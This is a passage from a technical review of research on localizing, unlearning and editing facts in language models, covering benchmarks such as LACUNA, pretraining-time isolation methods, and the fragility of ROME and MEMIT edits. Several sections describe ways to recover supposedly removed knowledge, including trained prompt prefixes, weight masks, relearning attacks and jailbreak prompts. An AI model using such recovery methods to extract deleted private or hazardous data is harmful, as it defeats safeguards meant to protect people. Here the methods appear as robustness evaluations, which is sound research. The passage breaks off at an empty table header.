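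Three groups of weights belong to the forget set and three to the retain set, so each set has 15% of the eligible weights to itself. The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. For each type, the model had memorized the details of 200 people, 100 to be forgotten and 100 to be retained.

Because the researchers knew which weights were the right ones, they could measure how precisely an unlearning method targets them. They scored each weight by how much the method changed it, or by how far the method reversed the change made by planting. The AUC of these scores is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's mask scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers computed several such scores and reported the most favourable one for each method.

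They compared SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit with an "oracle" that is given the mask. AlphaEdit edits middle-layer MLPs by formula. The oracle uses gradient difference to train only the forget set's weights. The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses. The memory columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

| Model and method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
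|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516 for every type of data in both models, barely above chance. It can forget without finding the right weights because many different changes satisfy its objective. The oracle's AUC is presumably below 1 because some weights in the mask hardly changed.

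The oracle update made the model forget the targeted information well, with phone numbers as the main exception. The 7B model still predicted 11.0% of the forgotten phone-number tokens correctly after the oracle update, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO. The oracle update also did little damage, lowering the 7B model's MMLU score by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by between 25 and 31. MemFlex seems to match the oracle in the 7B rows when measured by the percentage of correct tokens, but it reduced the average probability of the retained answers to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

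The researchers then tried to recover the forgotten data. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other people, prompted it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their details leaked at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex generally leaked a lot, though MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The oracle leaked least for email addresses, followed by SimNPO, which was as resistant as the oracle for phone numbers and driver's licences.

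### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting leads to better unlearning, while Lee and colleagues found no benefit from it. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because LACUNA has no matched control for location. Its oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective and in the number and location of the weights it trains. LACUNA reports no run of gradient difference on a random mask of the same size. Training only 15% of the weights could explain much of the oracle's smaller drop on MMLU. In the yes/no trial, freezing a random 70% of the components likewise protected general language ability.

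LACUNA stores the people to retain in their own weights, which the oracle can't touch. This also gives the oracle an advantage it didn't have in Lee and colleagues' TOFU experiment, where the retain set was trained into the whole model, including the vectors that later stored the forget set. A proper control for LACUNA would therefore need two random masks, one that avoids the retained people's weights and one that doesn't. If the first did as well as the oracle, the benefit would come from leaving those weights alone rather than from finding the data to forget.

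The choice between value vectors and scattered weights seems less likely to explain the difference. In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues planted data in whole attention heads and neurons instead of scattered weights, and the models memorized it about as well. But they did not compare unlearning under the two designs, and the scattered weights included some in attention blocks, which Lee and colleagues left out.

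The two teams also measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention immediately after unlearning. By that measure, cancelling a fact is as good as removing it, but later training might disturb the cancellation and bring the fact back. Location could therefore matter for relearning but not for the immediate trade-off, and both teams would then be right. LACUNA's resurfacing results for email addresses fit this idea. Its results for phone numbers and licences don't, because SimNPO resisted resurfacing equally well while hardly targeting the right weights. Running gradient difference on random masks and then repeating the attack would test the idea directly.

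### When the storage site is not the best place to intervene

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether a method can find where a planted fact is stored and, separately, whether that location is the best place to unlearn it. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either a LoRA adapter or the model's own weights. Their localization score identified the right storage site with an AUROC (the same measure as LACUNA's AUC) of 0.981. They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, once in each place, training about 6 million weights each time. The storage site was the better place to unlearn only 17 of the 36.

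That figure mostly reflects a general advantage for LoRA, which did better on 35 of the 36 facts, so it doesn't show that storage is irrelevant. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the study's 18 matched pairs suggest, the better site had to match the storage site about half the time. The result is good evidence that how easily a set of weights can be trained may matter more than whether the fact is stored there. It is weaker evidence about choosing between two places of the same kind, the choice Lee and colleagues tested.

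Qian and colleagues therefore rank weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself. For a group of weights g, such as one value vector, let u be the direction of the planned step and ∇L the gradient of some test loss, both restricted to g. A small step of size η changes that loss by about −η · ⟨∇L, u⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The researchers estimate this effect for four kinds of data: the forget set (F), the retain set (R), other behaviour to protect (P) and neutral text (N). Positive values mean useful forgetting for F and damage for R and P. The Intervention Score is

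score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose group A has F = 0.6, R = 0.1, P = 0.2 and N = 0.1, while group B has F = 0.9, R = 0.5, P = 0.1 and N = 0.2. Ignoring ε, A scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 4 and B scores (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2. A ranks higher although changing B would cause more forgetting, because B's update would also do more damage and affect neutral text more.

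The score depends on the objective. On data derived from TOFU, only about a quarter of the value vectors chosen for NPO were also chosen for SimNPO. Because training changes the model, the full method can also replace up to 10% of the chosen vectors late in the run if a short trial suggests that this would help.

On the TOFU data, the method's score, defined as forgetting minus collateral damage, was only 0.005 higher than that of random selection with NPO and 0.007 higher with SimNPO. Random selection beat seven of the nine other selection methods under both objectives, which supports the finding of Lee and colleagues.

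Random selection did much worse on LACUNA's 7B model. The table shows the same kind of score, averaged over 12 runs, for some existing methods. The scales for NPO and SimNPO are not comparable.

| Value vectors chosen by | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 1.61 |
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Activation patching | 5.09 | 1.32 |

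The choice of vectors clearly mattered here. The better methods may have chosen vectors that are easier to train, or those where planting had changed the masked weights most. They probably didn't do better by finding the planted data, because LACUNA's masks are scattered so evenly that nearly every value vector contains about the same share of the forget set's weights. Activation patching beat random selection with SimNPO but not with NPO.

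In separate runs, the Intervention Score with late revision averaged 6.19 with NPO, compared with 5.35 to 5.76 for three existing methods. With SimNPO it averaged 1.78, compared with 1.21 to 1.27. These margins are uncertain, because MemFlex scored 5.50 with NPO in these runs but 6.37 in the runs described above. Nearly all of the gain came from the initial choice, since revising it added less than 0.01.

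With gradient difference, the objective that LACUNA's oracle used, the method did worse than five of the eight existing methods. It trailed Projected Causal by 7.1 points on average, mainly because of a 28.5-point gap on birth cities. The two nearly tied when birth cities were excluded, but Projected Causal led again when the researchers repeated those runs with new seeds. The gradient difference results include no random control, so they can't provide the comparison missing from LACUNA.

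### Fixing the location during training

Developers could avoid the search by deciding during pretraining where a model will store certain knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this with data-dependent masks. The set S of trainable weights, which stays fixed throughout training in the general formula for a localized update, changes from one example to the next, so biology texts can update one part of the model and history texts another. LACUNA uses the same technique to plant its data.

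Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training depended on the label of each article:

- Biology articles used the whole model to make predictions but updated only the reserved weights.
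- For a random 10% of the other articles, the reserved weights were set to zero, so that the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers deleted the reserved weights. At any given level of general performance, the model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles. This is possible because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, and some of what the model learned from them went into the reserved weights. The method's drawback was equivalent to losing about 5 or 6% of the training compute.

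Researchers used English and Spanish stories to test how well this works when some labels are missing. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This leakage into the remaining weights fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters.

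The biology knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data that was half biology, a model unlearned with RMU regained ordinary biology performance in 50 steps. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, as did a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. This is good evidence for separating knowledge during pretraining, but it doesn't show that finding the right weights in an ordinary model would give the same protection. The researchers also used small models and measured only how well these predicted text.

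*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module of extra neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training on it, and the removal withstood malicious fine-tuning. LoRA adapters trained on top of a model that had never seen the sensitive data worked about as well. A module therefore doesn't need to be in a special place, as long as the knowledge isn't stored anywhere else. When half the data had no labels, GRAM isolated the subjects better than either LoRA or data filtering.

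Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in its Claude models or tested it at the scale of the largest models. The company cautions that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measured how much such entanglement affects unlearning. They trained six copies of the Wikipedia model, using SGTM for 0 to 100% of the training steps. More SGTM made the model's hidden states for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model, instead of deleting the reserved weights, and compared the damage to other knowledge after the same amount of forgetting. With WGA and RMU, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in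 the one trained without SGTM. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

SGTM may also have changed other properties of the models. But the unlearning methods did not use information about where the biology knowledge was stored, so the smaller damage came from how the models had been trained rather than from a better choice of weights to update.

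## Whether the old knowledge is still there

An edited model can give the new answer while still containing the old one. An update removes a fact if the updated weights can no longer produce the old answer, and hides it if the model still stores the fact but has stopped using it. The usual editing tests can't distinguish removal from hiding, because they check the model's replies to questions about the edited fact. This matters to a developer who wants to delete private data, since someone else may find a way to recover hidden knowledge.

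Researchers look for hidden knowledge by undoing the edit, rewording the question, inspecting the weights or hidden states, or briefly retraining the model. In the most convincing tests, they work out how to recover old answers using one set of facts, then apply the same method to a different set. The method can't have supplied the answers to the second set, so if the model gives them more often than guessing would, they probably come from the model itself.

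### Undoing an edit

ROME's edited matrix is the old matrix plus a rank-one change. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that change without the original weights or any information about the edit. They split the edited matrix into components ordered by strength and deleted the strongest few. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component was almost parallel to ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Deleting up to 15 components restored the original model's next token for as many as 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

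Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, refined this method to reverse only chosen edits. They trained gates that shrink individual entries within the strongest components instead of deleting whole components. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, 74% of the edits they wanted to keep still gave the same output, compared with 21% when they deleted the components. They conclude that edits stay fairly separate inside the matrix if there aren't too many.

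Different edits also have something in common. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets the same entries of the edited matrix to zero, whichever fact the edit changed. The training objective favored masks that made the model prefer the old answer and kept its predictions close to the original ones, and it penalized masks that removed more than 10% of the entries. They trained the mask on 3,000 ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 facts for training and 1,000 for testing, and masked only the last edited layer. The table shows the results for the test facts.

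| Editor and model | Entries removed (%) | Old answer preferred (%) | Original top prediction restored (%) | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
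| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7% of the time. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten types of relation absent from its training data.

Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits work by drowning out the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed about 35 times as much to the answer as usual, and later attention layers then contributed much more too. The mask removed most of this increase in the attention layers but left the later MLPs mostly unchanged. Keeping the mask on while ROME made new edits cut their success rate from 98% to 38%.

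This is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT mostly hide the old facts, but weaker evidence about where those facts survive. The edited matrix is the old matrix plus a change, so the old answer could come from the edited layer once the mask weakens that change. It could also come from layers that the edit never touched.

### Recovering old answers through the prompt

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing any weights. They trained 16 vectors, placed before the prompt, to bring back the old answers to 1,000 edited facts, then tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the original model's top prediction returned for 80% of these facts. With AlphaEdit the figure was between 80% and 85%, so its projection protects other facts without making the replaced one harder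 to recover. A prefix of ordinary text tokens recovered 49%.

A prefix could work by changing the key the model computes for the subject, so that it overlaps less with the edited key and picks up less of the edit. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64 to 87%. However, the reduction was similar for facts the prefix failed to recover, so a smaller contribution can't fully explain the recovery. The prefix also raised factual accuracy in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average, so part of its effect may be to improve recall in general.

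Ordinary text before the question can also bring the old answer back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit and 55% after ROME. The researchers built the test from cases in which such reversals had occurred, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. They traced the reversals to attention heads in later layers and found little trace of the old answer at the subject's last token in the early layers. This pattern could mean that the heads retrieve stored knowledge, but it would also appear if they copied the answer from the summary.

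### Concept vectors after unlearning

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for surviving knowledge directly in the model's weights. They started with the value vectors of the MLP blocks. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one vector in LLaMA2-7B, the highest-scoring tokens included "Harry", "Hog" and "wand", which suggests it encodes information about Harry Potter.

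Each model has about 352,000 value vectors, so Hong and colleagues filtered them by average token score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens expressed a concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate vector and kept the vector only if the model's answers changed substantially for that concept but stayed similar for five others. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, has 285 concepts, 105 in LLaMA2-7B and 180 in OLMo-7B.

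The table shows what several unlearning methods did to LLaMA2-7B. The first column is the Jaccard similarity between the vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The other columns give BLEU scores, from 0 to 1, for how closely the model's answers match its original ones. Needle is a reference method that is given the right vector, adds noise to it and applies gradient ascent to that vector alone.

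| Method | Top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO with a preservation loss | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| The same, training only the MLPs' second matrices | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, meaningless new answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

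The training-based methods changed the answers a great deal but hardly changed the vectors. Limiting NPO to the matrices that contain the vectors made almost no difference, so training the right kind of component was not enough to change the vectors much. MEMIT changed the vectors more and did less damage to other concepts.

The model may be unable to use an unchanged vector, because training may have altered the earlier weights that activate it. Hong and colleagues therefore tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. After DPO, the average activation of the concept vectors was 1.42, compared with 2.50 in the original model. The most effective jailbreak raised it to 2.16, but it raised the original model's activation by a similar amount, so it was not specifically reversing the unlearning.

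When the strength of each method was varied on ten concepts, Needle and MEMIT resisted jailbreaks while doing less damage to other concepts than the training-based methods did. This supports changing the stored knowledge directly, at least when its location is known. But the benchmark includes only concepts with one clearly important vector, and Needle is given the location of that vector. After Needle was applied, the model also still gave many of its original answers about the concept (a score of 0.462), presumably because other weights encode the rest of the knowledge.

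### Finding where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would remove facts instead of hiding them if it targeted better-chosen parts of the model. Like Meng and colleagues, they divide factual recall into two stages. The first, which they call fact lookup, happens in the early MLPs. The second, attribute extraction, happens in the later attention heads and MLPs, which produce the answer.

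Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the final output, so Guo and colleagues call them "output tracing". They expected these methods to favour extraction components, which affect the answer directly. Changing those components could stop the model from stating a fact in one format while leaving the fact available in others. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching fit this expectation well, selecting 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing fit it less well, selecting 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights.

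To find the lookup layers for sports, the researchers trained a linear probe after each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, using 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. The probes' accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers used the MLPs in those layers as the lookup selection and left out some attention heads that also seemed to contribute.

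CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so the researchers used path patching in two steps:

1. They patched the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output. Components that strongly changed the score gap between the right answer and a wrong one counted as extraction components.
2. They patched the paths from each MLP to those extraction components. MLPs that changed the gap by more than 0.02 counted as lookup components.

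This is laborious because someone has to do the analysis by hand, interpret the results and set a cut-off for each new kind of fact. The selection isn't small either, since the lookup MLPs for the CounterFact facts contained about 1.1 billion weights.

The researchers then trained the selected components by gradient descent to give the new answers, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and general text prediction. They compared lookup with causal tracing, attribution patching, random components and random MLPs, all with the same number of trainable weights. They also trained all the MLPs and, separately, the whole model. They tuned the learning rate only for lookup, causal tracing and whole-model training. The other comparisons reused those rates, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

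### How well lookup edits held up

In the first task, the researchers trained the model to give 16 or 64 athletes new sports. All methods did about equally well on the prompt used in training. When the researchers asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, lookup localization beat the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.

In the relearning test, each edited model was retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for those edited with lookup. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the lookup result shows no sign that the old knowledge returned. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that relearning gaps are hard to interpret when methods start from different levels of forgetting.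 Here the methods started from roughly equal levels, so a difference in starting point is unlikely to explain the gap.

Lookup compares much less favourably with the simpler baselines. Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" with lookup in the relearning test. So the test mainly shows that causal tracing chose poor places to train. It gives little reason to think that localizing training to the lookup layers protects against relearning better than not localizing.

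The researchers also used probes to look for the old sport in the edited models. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes identified it almost perfectly in some early layers. After lookup edits, they found the old sport less often and the new sport in earlier layers. Part of this difference is built into the design, because updating later layers can't change the hidden states before them. In Gemma-2-9B, training random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model gave results comparable to those of lookup edits.

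Most methods roughly tied in a second task, which changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. Lookup was only slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Relearning was uninformative here, since every model regained 100% accuracy. After seeing that half of the athletes played basketball, a model could reasonably infer that the others did too.

On CounterFact, lookup did best on multiple-choice questions and usually on paraphrases, with slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts. Random components did better on paraphrases when the researchers made the edits in four successive batches. Retraining recovered no more than 7% of the old answers with any method, so that test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

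Guo and colleagues also trained the models to forget which sport each basketball player plays, without supplying a new answer. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport, along with their MMLU scores.

| Components trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
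| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After an update guided by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still chose it on 77% of the multiple-choice questions, which clearly shows that an update can hide knowledge without removing it. Lookup beat whole-model training by about 9 points on those questions and 2 points on MMLU. The random control is uninformative because it failed to make the model forget even on the original prompt. A low multiple-choice score doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, since a model could get one by never answering "basketball".

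### Is localization useless for editing?

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will succeed, and some researchers took this as evidence against localization in general. Guo and colleagues agree about causal tracing, which often did no better in their tests than updating the whole model. Nearly all their methods succeeded on the first pass, so that test can't show whether localization helps. Their best evidence that localization can help is the multiple-choice results on athlete edits, where updating the lookup MLPs also worked better than updating random MLPs of the same total size.

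That evidence supports one kind of localization, mainly for robustness to new question formats. The evidence that it removes the old knowledge is weaker. The researchers also trained vectors at the end of the prompt to recover old answers, much as Baser and colleagues later did with a prefix. For most tasks and models, this recovered little after any kind of edit. On athlete edits in Gemma-2-9B, it recovered over 60% of the old answers after output-tracing edits and under 40% after lookup edits, but it also recovered under 40% after whole-model training.

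Choosing early MLPs isn't enough to remove a fact either. In LLaMA-3.2, MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8, close to the range Guo and colleagues identified for sports facts in Llama-3-8B, yet a mask on one of those layers reversed most of its edits. The kind of update may matter as much as its location. MEMIT adds a calculated change for particular subjects, while Guo and colleagues retrained the MLPs with examples of what to change and what to keep. Comparing both kinds of update in the same layers, with the same recovery tests, would show how much each contributes. Boglioni and colleagues knew where the facts were stored, but even their retraining test lacked the random control needed to attribute the result to the location.

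## How edited models hold up under many edits and harder questions

Most of the tests that made ROME and MEMIT look successful apply a few edits, or one large batch, and then use prompts close to the edited sentence. A developer who maintains a model would keep adding corrections, users would ask about them in their own words, and someone might later fine-tune the model for another purpose. Researchers have tested all three situations and re-tested the fine-tuning baseline that the editing methods originally beat.

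### One edit after another

In sequential editing, each edit starts from the model that the earlier edits produced. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) tracked how many earlier edits still worked (retention) and how many unrelated facts stayed intact (locality). With ROME, both fell to zero in GPT-2 XL within 25 edits, and GPT-J collapsed in the same way. With MEMIT, both stayed at 100% in GPT-J through the last recorded checkpoint. Singh concludes that the collapse is specific to ROME and that editing weights is not inherently unstable.

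Longer runs of edits count against that conclusion. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, made 1,000 edits one at a time in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even by a lenient measure, at most 5.8% of MEMIT's edits and 11.4% of ROME's worked at the end, and the models could answer almost no unrelated questions. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, and its scores fell sharply as the batches got smaller. This is because its original formula protects only what the model knew before editing and has no term for facts from earlier batches. In a run of five batches of 20 facts each, later edits damaged the first batch and were themselves less successful. MEMIT seems to delay the collapse that happens early with ROME.

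In *Beyond Update Counts* (October 2026), Zhao, Yin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the damage done by ROME and MEMIT. For each of 64 groups of CounterFact facts, they made four edits in a row in a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. They set the strength of each method so that both inserted new facts about equally well. On prompts about neighbouring facts, ROME changed the model's most likely next token 14.7% of the time and MEMIT 6.6%. On the main measure, the share of neighbouring facts left intact, MEMIT did better by 3.4 percentage points, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% range ran from −0.4 to 7.1.

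The researchers used these results to plan a larger test with 160 new groups, in which the two methods did differ. ROME broke 4.6% of neighbouring facts and MEMIT 2.1%, a gap of 2.6 points (1.1 to 4.3). But ROME did less damage than MEMIT on other data, by 7.5 points on zsRE and 15.9 points on a third dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, MEMIT did less damage on CounterFact and zsRE, but both methods exceeded the 5-point limit on damage that the researchers had set.

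ROME's edit strength mattered more than these differences between methods. In an earlier test on 32 groups, ROME caused 5 to 6 points of damage at its low setting, 18 to 26 at its default and 35 to 42 at its high setting. The comparisons with MEMIT used the low setting, so they probably understate the damage ROME does in typical use.

### Why repeated edits break a model

Repeated editing increases the norm of the edited matrices, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entries. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* found that the norm rose after every edit in LLaMA3-8B. Over runs of up to 10,000 edits, it reached more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit, while the norms of matrices in other layers stayed the same. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same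 growth when fine-tuning repeatedly updated a fixed part of the model, so the editing formulas are not the only cause. Activations after the edited layers shrank and changed direction, so later layers received inputs unlike those they had learned to process.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) explains the growth as a feedback loop. An editor computes each target vector using the current model. If earlier edits have enlarged the vectors in that model, the next target tends to be larger too, and inserting it enlarges the weights again. The norm then grows by a roughly constant percentage per edit. An increase of 1% per edit, for example, would multiply it by 2.7 after 100 edits and by 145 after 500. In the experiments, hidden states for 1,000 unrelated prompts drifted much further between 100 and 500 edits than over the first 100. The paper proposes rescaling each target vector to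 a size typical of the unedited model, which breaks the loop.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits distort the weight matrices' strongest directions, which general abilities depend on. Filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions preserved the abilities through long runs of edits. Chavan and colleagues used much the same approach in ordinary fine-tuning, and neither method requires knowing where a fact is stored.

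*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) recounts that ROME's early collapse was partly due to its use of two inconsistent kinds of key vector. But Yang, Sun and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME in their runs of 1,000 edits, so the inconsistency can't explain why those models failed.

### How the usual tests inflated success

Many editing studies measure success with teacher forcing. The tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks whether the model would have predicted each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) notes that this takes a single pass through the model and that no prediction depends on the model's own earlier output. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would begin with "Albert".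 The tester counts one error but still supplies "Wilhelm", and the model then correctly predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen". If each name is one token, the model scores two out of three, even though it would not have given that answer on its own.

Yang, Sun and colleagues measured how much this and other testing habits contribute. They edited Llama-3-8B to correct its wrong answers to real questions, one fact at a time, restarting from the original model for each edit. They then made the test more realistic step by step. The table gives the success rates in per cent. FT-M is a fine-tuning baseline that trains part of the model on the new answer.

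| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in editing, teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last step causes the largest drop. Before it, the test cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything the model wrote afterwards. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, correctly began with "April 1st" but then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Others repeated the answer over and over. Teacher forcing also hides this problem because it fixes the length of the answer in advance, so the full effect of teacher forcing is larger than the drop in the third row.

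ROME and MEMIT did better than the paper's headline figure suggests. That figure, a fall from about 96% to 38.5%, is an average across six methods in Llama-2-7B, including two that store edits in added modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and FT-M 61.1%. With these three methods, a single edit therefore worked a little more than half the time under realistic conditions, and FT-M, a simple fine-tuning baseline, did about as well as the two editors based on causal tracing.

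### Overfitting and implied facts

If an edit changes a model's answer for the Space Needle's city to Paris, its answer for the country should also change to France. Researchers call such implied changes ripple effects. MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, tests for them with multi-hop questions, which combine an edited fact with others the model learned in training. RippleEdits, from 2024, also checks that unrelated facts about the same subject stay the same.

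Editing methods have done poorly both after many edits and on harder questions. Singh made the same 100 edits with each of several methods and scored the models on RippleEdits. In GPT-J, ROME scored 13.1% and AlphaEdit 14.1%, compared with 7.4% for the unedited model. In Qwen2.5-7B, ROME scored 14.5%, slightly below the unedited model's 15.2%. Putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked far better, scoring 39.6% in GPT-J and 43.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

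One reason is that an edit can attach the new answer to the subject instead of to the fact. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, trace this to MEMIT's equation, which requires a layer to return a certain vector whenever it receives the subject's key. The equation does not favour the intended rule (the Space Needle is in Paris) over a cruder one that also meets this requirement (the answer is "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up).

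When asked about other properties of an edited subject, three models edited with MEMIT rated the newly inserted answer as more likely than the correct one in 70 to 75% of cases, compared with 2 to 6% before editing. When asked about the edited property of a different subject, they did so in only 18 to 21% of cases, up from 10 to 16%. CounterFact's neighbours are of this second kind, so the standard locality test largely misses errors about the edited subject's other properties.

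Some of the overfitting comes from the learning rate used to find the target vector. ROME and MEMIT set it to 0.5, and most later methods kept the same rate. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces vectors much larger than the model's normal ones, and that lowering it to 0.01 brings them back into the normal range. With only this change, MEMIT scored better on every measure in their comparison than MEMIT-LTI, a version that adds three sets of constraints based on research into how models recall facts. The oversized vectors may also contribute to the growth in weights under repeated editing, though Ye and colleagues did not test this.

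Edited models do less badly on multi-hop questions than older benchmarks suggested. Those benchmarks usually ask a model to complete a sentence with the final answer, without room to work it out. Ye and colleagues asked edited chat models the questions as a user would, and had another model score the replies for accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before editing | FT | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
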